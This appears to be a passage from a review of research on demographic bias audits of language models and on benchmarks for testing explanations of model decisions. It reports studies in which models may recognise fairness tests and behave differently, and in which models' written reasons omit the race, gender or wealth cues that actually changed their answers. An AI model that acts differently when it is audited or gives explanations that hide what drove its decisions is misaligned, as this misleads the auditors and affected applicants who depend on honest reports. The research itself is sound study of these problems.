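The text that a name swap leaves unchanged can also reveal the applicant's background. *Beyond the Name* (2026) tested nine open-weight models on 620 de-identified CVs that all declared the same languages. The models still recovered the applicant's sociocultural background from the prose at a rate of 0.757. Deleting names therefore doesn't make a hiring decision blind to background, and swapping them in an audit may create applicants whose names don't match their histories.

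### Hiring audits that contradict each other

Keita and colleagues review the earlier audits, as does *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026). Tamkin and colleagues (2023) and Gaebler and colleagues (2024) found that models favoured women and minorities. An, Acquaye and colleagues (2024) asked models to write hiring emails, and the models accepted White applicants more often than Hispanic ones, though acceptance rates varied across 820 prompt templates. An, Huang and colleagues (2025) had a GPT model score about 361,000 CVs, and it gave higher scores to women but lower ones to Black men. Nghiem and colleagues (2024) found that models favoured some groups when choosing between candidates but penalised the same groups when setting salaries one at a time.

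These studies used different models, names, prompts and outcomes, so comparing them can't show which difference matters. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) kept the design fixed and varied the model. It used 6,006 real entry-level job postings and four pairs of applicants for each, or 24,024 pairs. The two applicants in each pair were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. Fourteen models decided whether to advance each applicant to a phone interview. The table shows six of the models.

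| Model | Released | Pairs with "yes" only for the White name | Pairs with "yes" only for the Black name | Gap in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 953 | 443 | +2.12 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 381 | 527 | −0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | February 2026 | 543 | 792 | −1.04 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 871 | 904 | −0.14 |
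| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 511 | 895 | −1.60 |

Only pairs with different decisions contribute to the gap. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the gap is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points in favour of White names. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names, and seven significantly favoured Black names after correction for the number of tests.

Gao and colleagues think that alignment training, which adjusts a model's behaviour after it has learned from text, first reversed the bias and then reduced it. They didn't test this explanation, and their evidence for the reversal includes only one model from 2023. Tamkin and colleagues had already found favouritism towards minorities that year.

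The resemblance between GPT-3.5-turbo and human employers is also limited. The model accepted 91 percent of applicants, so a White name raised the chance of a callback by only about 2 percent, compared with 50 percent in the 2004 experiment. GPT-5.4-mini decided more pairs differently than GPT-3.5-turbo did (1,775 compared with 1,396), but its changes almost cancelled out, leaving no significant gap. Without a paraphrase baseline, nobody can tell whether a trivial rewording would have changed as many decisions.

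Ten of the twelve later models tested favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found that five models also favoured women with Japanese prompts and CVs, even when instructed to disregard name and gender.

Keita and colleagues found the opposite for salaries. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 CVs, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, and asked five models to estimate a salary for each version. Every model estimated higher average salaries for the male versions, by 0.98 to 2.82 percent. GPT-4o-mini, which both studies tested, gave women more callbacks in one and men higher salaries in the other, so an auditor who measured only one outcome would have misjudged the model's gender bias.

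The two studies also signalled gender differently. In one of Keita and colleagues' examples, the female version describes an "understanding" professional and "people manager", and the male version a "technical" professional and "technical lead". Pay estimates for those jobs might reasonably differ. When 300 CVs had the same descriptions in both versions, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. Where this effect was detectable, it accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap. The rest came from the descriptions, so the headline figures overstate the effect of the name.

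### Realistic prompts and dialect

Some of the largest gaps appear when the prompt resembles a real hiring process. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) started with simple prompts that included instructions against bias, and the models treated candidates almost equally across race and gender. When they added a company's name, location and description of its culture, and sometimes an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates, differences in interview rates reached 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates. The models' written reasoning contained neutral-sounding justifications and did not reveal the bias.

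Part of this increase may come from the yes-or-no format of the decision. A name can change the decision only for candidates near the cut-off, so a stricter employer can produce a larger gap even if the name has the same effect on how the model rates each candidate. But that can't be the whole explanation, since company details alone could also produce a gap.

Karvonen and Marks also replaced the names with membership of a college's alumni network. Some versions named Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, and others named Georgetown or Emory. The change of college still produced bias, although a college signals prestige and region as well as race. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that assertive or caring vocabulary in the job advertisement triggered gender bias, and that inclusive or culturally coded language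 triggered racial bias.

Changing the dialect of a text can put a group at a disadvantage even where changing names gives it an advantage. Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found that models suggested less prestigious jobs for speakers of African American English. However, translating a text into another dialect changes its grammar and apparent formality throughout, so the effect is even harder to attribute to race than the effect of a name.

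### Does the question's format decide the result?

Lukk (2026) offered an explanation for the contradictory findings. In a benchmark about charitable aid, the same models favoured minority applicants when rating requests one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether this reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage.

They took 12 fictitious applications in each domain and combined each with 40 names, five for every combination of four racial or ethnic groups and two genders. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged them in three formats:

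- a rating from 1 to 5
- a yes-or-no decision
- a ranking of four candidates, with ties allowed

Some of the rankings compared one application under four names, which makes the test's purpose obvious. Others disguised the purpose by using applications of different quality, with each group appearing equally often at each quality level and list position. Placebo rankings had the same structure but used names from a single group, so any "group" difference in them had to be a false alarm.

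The study used 40,726 requests. The main analysis had 36 planned comparisons, one for each combination of three domains, three formats and four contrasts (Black, Hispanic and Asian names against White ones, and women against men). None was significant after correction for multiple testing, and the predicted reversal between rating and ranking did not appear.

A non-significant result may only mean that there was too little data. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore also used equivalence tests, which check whether the data rule out an effect of a given size. They chose that size in advance, based on the effects Lukk had published. The table gives their results for Black versus White names in hiring.

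| Format | Estimated gap (95% interval) | Size to rule out | Largest gap compatible with the test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rating, in points | 0.047 (0.002 to 0.092) | 0.090 | 0.084 |
| Ranking, in list positions | 0.008 (−0.044 to 0.060) | 0.067 | 0.052 |

The last column uses the 90 percent interval, as equivalence tests do. The ranking result includes 600 extra rankings that the researchers commissioned after seeing that their first sample was too small to be conclusive. The results also rule out a rating gap of the published size in lending and triage. For rankings, the smallest effects the researchers could reliably detect were 0.132 positions in lending and 0.232 in triage, so they could have missed a gap of the published size.

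The study rules out the published effect but does not show that there is no effect. Black applicants received slightly higher ratings in four of the five models, and before correction the interval excluded zero in both hiring and lending. The thresholds came from an earlier study, not from a judgement about how much bias is harmless. Because the rankings allowed ties, the study does not show what happens when a model must put equal candidates in order.

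The researchers also planted disparities in the triage rankings to test whether their analysis would find them. It estimated a disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19. It estimated those of 0.10 and 0.05 as 0.08 and 0.03, with intervals that included zero. The method can therefore detect large disparities, but the test is weak evidence about effects as small as those in dispute.

Being listed first also raised a candidate's ranking by 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest demographic effect on rankings was 0.049 standard deviations. The interval for the difference between the two effects included zero, so the position effect is comparable to the demographic one but not reliably larger. The study's title somewhat overstates this result.

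The null results may have occurred because the models did not associate the names with any group, which Vohra and Ravikiran did not measure. A Chilean audit shows that a model can make such an association without using it in its decisions, so measuring associations cannot replace testing decisions. In *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, Abdullah X (2026) asked eight models how likely people with certain surnames were to have attended prestigious schools and universities. The models gave elite surnames a probability of high status up to 62 points higher than common surnames. But when the same surnames appeared on otherwise identical applications, five models showed a difference of less than 0.1 standard deviations, and the other three gave imprecise or borderline results.

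### Pain treatment

In the United States, doctors tend to give minority patients less pain treatment than White patients. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, tested whether language models do the same. They gave medical cases to 17 models in 24 configurations, some with step-by-step reasoning and some without. Each case appeared with patients of four racial or ethnic groups and both sexes, identified by either an explicit label or a name. The models rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and decided whether to offer an opioid.

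None of the 1,386 comparisons with a White man was significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons across the whole study. Six were significant when they corrected only within each model's results, and all six favoured Black patients. The largest of these differences in opioid offers was 10 percentage points.

The null result for pain ratings is firm. Most of the evidence comes from 50 cases written by a clinician, where 237 of 238 rating differences were equivalent to zero within a quarter of a point. The ratings depended almost entirely on the medical case, so even a small effect of the patient's identity would have been easy to detect.

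The effect of identity on opioid decisions is harder to estimate precisely because each answer is yes or no. If changing the patient's identity flips the decision in five of 50 cases, about equally often in each direction, then with one answer per case the 90 percent interval extends about 7 percentage points to either side. In the actual data, only 170 of the 238 differences in opioid offers were equivalent to zero within a margin of 5 points, and 229 were within a margin of 10. An earlier experiment with six cases could not exclude differences of about 20 points.

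Even 10 points is a generous margin. Young and Matthews cite a study of emergency departments in which 45 percent of women and 56 percent of men received an opioid, so the margin is nearly as wide as the gap in human care. Nine of the 17 configurations tested on these cases also offered White men an opioid at least 95 percent of the time. These configurations could hardly offer one to any other group more often, so their small differences are weaker evidence of equal treatment.

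The choice of model made a much larger difference. One model recommended the high dose for White men in 6 percent of responses, and another did so in 93 percent.

### Different cues, different verdicts

Name audits often assume that other signals of the same group would give similar results. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues tested this assumption in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026), using 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice. They signalled race through first names, an explicit label, earlier conversations with a real user, or African American English. For each cue, they measured how much the answer to each prompt differed from the answer to the same prompt without a cue.

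Three different lists of Black names produced almost identical patterns of change, with an average correlation of about 0.99. The correlation was 0.84 between names and explicit labels, but only 0.49 between dialect and the other cues. The choice of cue mattered more than the group it signalled. Black and White versions of the same cue had a correlation of 0.98, while different cues for the same group averaged 0.66.

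The direction of the measured bias also changed with the cue. In eight of nine combinations of model and task, at least one cue significantly favoured Black users while another significantly favoured White users. The same was true of men and women. But with up to a million prompts per list of names, even a tiny gap can be statistically significant, so the reversals do not show that any of the gaps is large.

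Part of the explanation is that models rarely infer race from indirect cues. When asked, GPT-5.2 identified users as Black in 99 percent of prompts with an explicit label, 9 to 36 percent with a Black name, and 10 percent with dialect. If a name affects a decision only when the model infers race from it, and it does so a fifth of the time, then an inference that lowers the outcome by 10 points will appear as a name effect of 2 points.

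But dialect can change a model's answers even when the model doesn't infer the user's race. OLMo-2 never inferred from dialect that a user was Black, yet dialect changed its answers more than any other model's. Dialect also makes a prompt simpler by standard readability measures, and readability predicted the answers in all nine combinations.

The right cue depends on the purpose of the audit. A CV screening system receives names, colleges and job titles, while a chatbot receives dialect and earlier messages. Tonneau and colleagues recommend testing several realistic cues and reporting the results for each separately. Averaging the results could hide a penalty for dialect if names produce an advantage.

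### When a model recognises the audit

Four applications that are identical except for the name look like a test, and a model may behave better in a test than in ordinary use. Vohra and Ravikiran showed the models the prompts they had been given earlier and asked them to describe the purpose in their own words. The models described 89 percent of the obvious comparisons as tests of fairness or bias, but only 2 percent of the disguised ones.

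A multiple-choice question can greatly exaggerate how often models recognise an audit. When the question offered "a test of fairness or demographic bias" as one of five answers, the models chose it for 70 percent of the disguised rankings, but also for 74 percent of the placebo rankings, which contained no demographic comparison.

The models ranked the candidates equal in every obvious comparison, and did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. They also described the hobby and neighbourhood comparisons as bias tests 89 percent of the time, so the study can't show whether they recognised a test and tried to appear fair or simply responded sensibly to four otherwise identical applications. Either way, such comparisons don't show what a model does when candidates differ.

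Recognition of the test is a less convincing explanation for the null results on single applications, because no model spontaneously described any of those applications as a fairness test. This doesn't rule out the explanation, since a model might respond to features of a test without mentioning them.

### How long an audit stays valid

New York City requires employers to obtain a bias audit of automated hiring tools, and each audit is valid for up to a year. Most employers use a model that another company can change during that year. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) ran the same audit in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026. Models decided how much to invest in a start-up, and Facchini varied the founder's name and university.

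Only one of the four models in the original audit, a version of GPT-4.1, was still available under the same identifier and through the same service a year later. Its overall pattern of nine effects had changed significantly (p = 0.005), even though the prompts were byte-for-byte identical. For example, an advantage for French names over White American ones fell from 0.30 standard deviations to zero. When the analysis allowed for differences between individual names, no single change was significant after correction, so the evidence supports a change in the overall pattern but not in any particular bias. Repeating the audit after five weeks showed no detectable change. The cause of the change is unknown, and the 2025 records are not enough to confirm which model answered.

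Founders from elite universities received more money in all 16 runs, across five providers, but the form of this bias could change when a new model replaced an old one. DeepSeek's older model funded these founders 7 percentage points more often than others, and its successor funded them 33 points more often. Among funded founders, however, their advantage in investment amount fell from about €30,000 to €9,000. An auditor who looked only at investment amounts would have concluded that the bias had shrunk.

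Providers promised between zero and six months' notice before withdrawing a model, and none of their contracts guaranteed that a model would stay the same. In both cases Facchini could check, the provider gave three months' notice instead of the promised six. Google redirected requests for one Gemini model to its successor while keeping the old name, and announced this in a changelog.

### What a defensible audit needs

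An audit should use several names for each group, because a single name can create a false finding. In Young and Matthews's study, Gemma 3 seemed to rate the pain of every other group slightly higher than that of White men. Almost all of the difference came from one of the two White male names, Greg Baker. The other groups' ratings were on average 0.13 points higher than Greg Baker's, but only 0.01 points higher than Todd Walsh's.

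The auditor also has to check that every group received the same applications, including in each subset of the data. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their instructions, Black applicants appeared to score 0.32 points lower than White ones. Their sampling had accidentally paired Black names with weaker applications, and the gap disappeared when they compared the same applications.

A swap test can detect bias only if the model has to make a judgment that the name or identity could affect. In a pilot, Young and Matthews included the patient's own pain rating in each case, and the four models copied it in 61 to 100 percent of responses. Such a test would find no disparity because the models were not assessing the pain. Adding a disparity of known size to the results can show whether the analysis would detect one, but not whether the models copied the rating.

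Audits need controls without any demographic change to show how often their method raises a false alarm. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) applied nine metrics to a system that ranks CVs. One of its borderline findings concerned the neutral version, which carried no demographic signal. A noise floor and a matched paraphrase serve a similar purpose for individual prompts.

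Before collecting data, the auditor should decide how large a disparity would matter for the people affected, and afterwards report whether the results rule out a disparity of that size. The auditor should also use the same outcomes and formats as the real system, and rotate the order of candidates if the system compares them.

Finally, an audit's result applies to the configuration tested. Young and Matthews ran the same Gemma 3 weights locally in a compressed form and through a commercial service at higher precision, with different software and prompt formats. The commercial version recommended the high opioid dose about 25 percentage points more often, though its pain ratings were almost the same. Facchini recommends recording the model version with every response and repeating the audit whenever the model changes, instead of once a year.

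## Testing explanations against known concept effects

An audit can show that changing a name alters a model's decisions, but a rejected applicant wants to know what drove their own. Some explanation methods score the influence of each concept in the text, such as education or gender, while others ask the model for its reasons. There is usually nothing to check these explanations against. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers judge faithfulness (how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning) through proxies that rest on different assumptions, so their conclusions can vary across tasks and models. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues, 2022) points out that earlier comparisons of explanation methods had mostly checked whether the methods agreed with each other, which does not establish that any of them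 is correct.

A causal benchmark independently checks an explanation by changing the concept, rerunning the model, and comparing the actual change in the output with the change the explanation implied.

### The effect of a concept on a model

Suppose a classifier gives a restaurant review a 0.80 probability of being favourable. If the food had been bad, the diner would have written a different review, and the classifier would have given that one a probability of 0.30. The effect of bad food on this output is −0.50. If the restaurant had been noisy instead, the probability would have been 0.70, an effect of −0.10.

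Write f for the model's output, C for the concept, and u for the circumstances that produced the text x. Then:

- Causal concept effect, for a population: E[f(X) | do(C = c′)] − E[f(X) | do(C = c)]
- Individual causal concept effect, for one text: E[f(X) | do(C = c′), U = u] − f(x)

The model usually gives a probability for each class, so a concept's effect is a list of changes in these probabilities, which add up to zero. Opposite effects on individual texts can cancel out in the average across the population, so Abraham and colleagues score explanation methods on individual effects. Measuring an individual effect requires someone to write the review that the same diner would have written after a different meal.

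### CEBaB: reviews edited by people

Abraham and colleagues paid crowdworkers to edit 2,299 reviews from the website OpenTable. Each edit was meant to make one aspect (food, service, ambiance or noise level) positive, negative or unmentioned, and to leave everything else unchanged. In a simplified example, a review praises the lobster and the decor but complains about a rude waiter, and a worker edits it to call the lobster terrible. This produced 15,089 texts. Five workers labelled the four aspects of each text, and five gave it an overall rating from one to five stars. For 99 percent of the edits, the majority label for the edited aspect matched the intended one.

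The reference effect is the difference between a sentiment classifier's outputs on a review and on an edited version of it. The explanation method has to estimate this difference without seeing the edited version. The reference effect measures how the edit changes the classifier's output, which may not match how it changes human ratings. Changing the description of the service from negative to positive raised human ratings by 0.98 stars on average, but it raised the predictions of BERT, an early language model trained here to predict the stars, by 1.42. A faithful explanation of that classifier should report an effect of 1.42 stars.

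The table shows the errors that six published methods, a matching baseline and random guesses made when explaining BERT. The direction error compares only the directions of the estimated and reference effects, the size error compares only their sizes, and the combined error is the Euclidean distance between them.

| Method | How it estimates the effect | Direction | Size | Combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
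| Matching | Finds a real review with the desired aspects and uses its prediction | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| S-Learner | Fits a simple model that predicts the classifier's output from the four aspects | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| INLP | Erases the concept from the classifier's internal representation | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| CONEXP | Compares average predictions for reviews with and without the concept | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
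| CausaLM | Trains a second model that cannot use the concept | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| TCAV | Measures sensitivity to a direction inside the network that stands for the concept | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| ConceptSHAP | Divides credit for the prediction among the concepts | 1.11 | 0.56 | 1.25 |
| Random guesses | | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.94 |

Most methods did not beat matching, which needs no access to the classifier's internals. For the lobster review, matching would mean finding another diner's review with bad food, good decor and bad service. None of the six methods estimated the size of effects better than matching did. INLP roughly tied with matching on direction, and S-Learner beat matching on the combined error.

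The combined error can make a method look better than it is when its estimates are close to zero. For an estimate of zero, the combined error and the size error both equal the size of the true effect. TCAV's combined error and size error are close to each other, and the direction of its estimates is no better than chance, as one would expect if the estimates were tiny. Yet its combined error is almost as low as that of matching.

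The comparison was also uneven. Matching and S-Learner used both the editors' intended change and predicted labels for all four aspects, while TCAV and ConceptSHAP used neither. INLP and CausaLM can only estimate the effect of removing a concept, not of changing its value, such as from good food to bad. The results are still a reason for caution about using these methods as they stood in 2022, but they don't show that the underlying ideas are worse than matching.

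### LIBERTy: texts from a simulated world

*LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) replaces the human editors with a structural causal model that includes a language model. The method produces each pair of texts in four steps.

1. Draw the values of the concepts from the equations, with random noise.
2. Draw a persona (some facts about the author's life) and a template for the structure of the text, and have GPT-4o write a text that expresses all the concept values.
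3. Set one concept to a new value, keep the noise, and recompute every concept that depends on it.
4. Have GPT-4o write the text again, with the same persona and template.

These steps are Pearl's abduction, action and prediction, except that the program recorded the noise, so nobody has to infer it. GPT-4o runs at temperature zero to avoid adding unrecorded randomness between the two versions.

The equations for job applicants show how a change spreads. They code a Black applicant as 0 for race, an age of 33 to 44 as 1, and a woman as 0 and a man as 1 for gender. Education runs from 0 (high school) to 3 (doctorate), and experience from 0 (two to five years) to 2 (more than ten years). Each result is rounded to the nearest level:

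- Education = 0.4 × (race + age + gender) + noise
- Experience = 0.5 × age + 0.3 × education + noise

For example, a Black woman aged 40 with noise terms of 0.05 and −0.1 has an education value of 0.45, which rounds to high school, and an experience value of 0.4, which rounds to two to five years. Setting gender to male raises the education value to 0.85, which rounds to a bachelor's degree, and the experience value to 0.7, which rounds to six to ten years. GPT-4o then writes a statement for a man with more education and experience. The reference effect of gender is therefore a total effect, which includes the effects mediated by education and experience. CEBaB's editors were told to hold the other aspects fixed, so its reference effects are meant to be direct.

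There are three datasets, with between 932 and 1,317 pairs each and texts of just over 300 words on average.

- **Workplace violence:** interviews with nurses, from which a model predicts whether the nurse will experience no violence, verbal violence or physical violence. The causal graph adapts an epidemiological study of nurses in Minnesota.
- **Disease detection:** posts on a medical forum, from which a model chooses between migraine, sinusitis and influenza. Here the disease causes the symptoms, so changing a symptom does not change the disease but may change the prediction.
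- **CV screening:** personal statements, which a model sorts into three grades.

Toker and colleagues explained five models. They trained DeBERTa-v3, T5 and a small Qwen-2.5 on each task, and gave Llama-3.1 8B and GPT-4o only instructions.

### Two ways to be wrong

Their main score, error distance, is the average of CEBaB's three errors. They added a second score, order-faithfulness, because many methods give importance scores on an arbitrary scale. It checks whether a method correctly ranks the effects of two changes to the same text. For example, two methods might explain the earlier review, where bad food has an effect of −0.50 and noise an effect of −0.10. For simplicity, the error here is the average absolute difference.

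| | Food | Noise | Average error | Food minus noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True effect | −0.50 | −0.10 | | −0.40 |
| First method | −5 | −1 | 2.70 | −4.00 |
| Second method | −0.28 | −0.30 | 0.21 | +0.02 |

The first method's scores are exactly ten times too large, so its error is very large, but the difference between them has the right sign, which gives it a perfect score for order. The second method's error is much smaller, but it ranks noise as slightly more harmful than the food. A restaurant owner deciding what to fix first would do better with the first method. The second is more useful for judging whether better food would have produced a favourable verdict, although it also underestimates the effect.

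A weakness of order-faithfulness is that it penalizes misordering effects of 0.300 and 0.301 as much as misordering effects of 0.1 and 0.5. It also compares signed effects, so an effect of +0.1 ranks above one of −0.5 even though the second concept matters more. Toker and colleagues use absolute sizes instead for rankings across a whole dataset.

### Why matching won again

The next table gives the main results for individual texts. The first two columns of scores are averages over all models and datasets, and the last two give order-faithfulness for two of the explained models.

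| Method | Error distance | Order-faithfulness | Explaining DeBERTa | Explaining GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Matching, with a network trained on the same task | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| Matching on predicted concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Matching on predicted concept values | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Matching on general similarity of sentences | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
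| Matching, with a network not trained on the task | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Counterfactuals written by Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| LEACE, which erases the concept (disease data only) | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.42 | – |

The best method finds similar texts using the internal representations of a DeBERTa network trained to predict the same label. When the model to explain is also a DeBERTa trained on that task, the method relies on a near copy of it, which probably explains much of the 0.88. For GPT-4o, its lead over the next method is only 0.02. A company that wants to explain a commercial model should expect results closer to those in the last column.

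Even the best method can miss the effect an auditor most wants to find. The three concepts with the largest effects on GPT-4o's CV grades were work experience, education and race. The best matching method listed education, work experience and age, omitting race.

The poor result for Gemini's counterfactuals is the opposite of what Gat and colleagues (2023) found on CEBaB, where counterfactuals written by a language model beat matching. Toker and colleagues think that language models did well there because they edit texts much as people do, with small local changes, and so could imitate the human-written reference. In LIBERTy, a change of gender may also bring a different degree and a longer career. Gemini had to predict these consequences, while the matching methods could search texts generated from the same equations as the reference counterfactuals.

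This explanation is plausible, but if it is right, the result partly measures whether Gemini can infer the rules of an invented world. A method that perfectly predicted GPT-4o's response to any given text would still score worse if it changed the applicant's education by the wrong amount. The choice of prompt may also have slightly lowered Gemini's score. Toker and colleagues say they used the best of four prompts, but another prompt in their comparison had a lower average error (0.54 against 0.57) and better order-faithfulness (0.58 against 0.54). The difference is too small to change the ranking.

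### Low sensitivity to race, gender and age

The same pairs also show how strongly each model responds to a concept, independently of any explanation. Toker and colleagues add up the absolute changes in all class probabilities, so moving 0.2 from one class to another counts as 0.4. The last row of the table gives the effect on the true label in the simulated world.

| | CV: race | CV: gender | CV: age | Nurses: race | Nurses: gender | Nurses: age |
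| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Llama-3.1 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Qwen-2.5, trained on the task | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 1.31 | 1.05 |
| Simulated world | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.91 | 0.48 | 1.27 | 1.15 |

Toker and colleagues conclude that proprietary models are much less sensitive to demographic concepts, probably because developers trained them to be. GPT-4o's figures are low in five of the six columns, even though the CV prompt included an instruction to consider demographic as well as professional details, and the other prompt linked race, gender and age to the risk of violence.

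But GPT-4o is the only proprietary model in the study, and a nurse's race affected its output more than it affected outcomes in the simulated world. GPT-4o was also less sensitive to some professional details, such as a nurse's type of licence (0.28, against 0.57 in the simulated world). Llama-3.1, whose weights are public, was barely sensitive to anything about the nurses, including their department and seniority. Neither model had been given data from the simulated world, so there was no reason to expect either to reproduce its effects. Safety training may well have contributed to the models' responses, but testing that would require comparing versions of one model before and after the training.

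### What else changes in the text

The two versions of a CEBaB review are real inputs, so the difference between the classifier's outputs is exactly the effect of the edit. Toker and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that CEBaB does not assess causal effects at all, only how well a method imitates human editing. But the effect of the edit may not be the effect of the concept, because an edit can change other things too. One pair in CEBaB is supposed to differ only in ambiance, which is negative in one version and unmentioned in the other. However, the first version says that the diners hated their afternoon at the restaurant and the second says that they loved it, and the overall rating goes from one star to five. A method that correctly gave ambiance a modest effect would lose points on this pair.

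Human editors also differ from each other. In 176 cases, two edits of the same review had the same goal, and the overall ratings of the results usually differed by at most one star. That difference is small compared with the effect of changing the food from bad to good (1.84 stars), but the same change in noise level has an effect of only 0.72 stars, so a single edit is an unreliable reference for the effect of noise level.

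LIBERTy avoids this variation by definition. It treats GPT-4o as part of the simulated world, so any difference in what GPT-4o writes after a concept changes counts as part of that concept's effect. This makes the counterfactuals exact, but the effects may not be the ones a reader has in mind. In one published pair, the only concept changed is an applicant's socioeconomic status, from low to medium, but the new statement adds that the applicant has led teams, has raised client engagement and has a proven track record. If a model grades the new statement higher, the increase counts in the reference as an effect of socioeconomic status, although a human recruiter would point to the achievements. In another pair, the program removes a patient's slight weakness, but the new post mentions trouble keeping up with the energy of a niece and nephew. Every text edit is a compound treatment to some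 extent, as Yang and colleagues argue, and LIBERTy has no paraphrase baseline that would show how much these additions matter.

Thirteen annotators checked samples of the texts. They rated the counterfactuals 4.44 out of 5 for how likely it was that the same person would have written them in a parallel world. This rating measures whether a pair is believable, but not whether anything besides the intended concept changed. The annotators found 94 percent of the intended concept values in the texts, but only 85 percent in the CVs.

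*RATE* (2024) offers a partial remedy for leakage. It was developed for reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. A language model rewrites a text to change the concept, then rewrites the result to change it back, and the method compares the scores of the two rewrites. Suppose a positive tone adds 0.5 points, and rewriting also improves the grammar, which adds 0.3. A negative original that scores 1.0 becomes a positive rewrite that scores 1.8, then a negative rewrite that scores 1.3. Comparing the positive rewrite with the original gives an effect of 0.8, but comparing it with the negative rewrite gives the correct 0.5, because both rewrites have the better grammar. An invented track record would not cancel out in this way if the writer added it only to applicants of higher status.

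### Who chooses the concepts

A method can score perfectly on food, service, ambiance and noise even if the classifier also relies on review length. Neither benchmark would detect this reliance, because each tests only a preset list of concepts.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026), a language model reads 30 job, loan or university applications and suggests concepts that might influence a decision, without seeing any decisions. A program then adds or removes each concept in hundreds or thousands of applications and tests whether approvals change. Besides effects of gender and race, the tests showed effects of Spanish fluency, English proficiency and formal writing that earlier manual studies had not covered. For example, QwQ-32B invited applicants with better Spanish to interviews 4 percentage points more often.

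An automatically generated list is longer but still incomplete, since it contains only items that are plausible according to the model that proposed them. It also contains near-duplicates, such as the six versions of gender in the hiring results, which differ in whether the edit changes pronouns, first names or an explicit label.

### Scoring a model's own reasons

*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of faithfulness in the explanations chatbots give when asked. Explanatory faithfulness, which concept effects can test, is whether the stated reasons reflect how the model decided. Causal faithfulness is whether the decision depends on the reasoning the model wrote out.

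*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-3.5 had to choose the better nurse from a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. It chose the woman in 74 percent of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, in 70 percent. Its explanations cited age, skills and character, but never gender.

Matton and colleagues turn this comparison into a score. For each concept in a question they measure

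- the causal effect: how far the model's distribution of answers moves when the concept changes (the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over the alternative values)
- the implied effect: the share of the model's explanations that cite the concept as a reason

Faithfulness is the correlation between the two across the concepts in the question. One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale, and asks who is generally incompetent. The table shows the results for GPT-4o.

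| Concept | Causal effect | Share of explanations that cite it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What each man was doing | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| What they had signed up for | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Their wealth | 0.64 | 0.00 |

The correlation of these three pairs is −0.50. Three points are very few, so Matton and colleagues use a statistical model that also uses data from the other questions. Its estimate of the correlation is −0.34, with a 90 percent interval from −0.92 to 0.28.

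GPT-4o almost always answered that the question could not be decided, and its explanations cited the question's ambiguity. But when the researchers removed the mention of the men's wealth, which left the question just as ambiguous, the model often picked the man who was asking for help. The mention of wealth evidently made it more cautious, probably because of safety training, and the explanations left this out. GPT-3.5 made this kind of omission less often, but its explanations more often hid an actual social bias. It still had the highest faithfulness score on these questions, so the score is a poor measure of how harmful the omissions are.

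Each dataset contributed only 30 questions.

| Model | Social bias questions (90% interval) | Medical exam questions (90% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The intervals overlap so much that the apparent advantage of the weakest model could be due to chance. The method also has no paraphrase baseline, so the causal effects may include ordinary sensitivity to wording.

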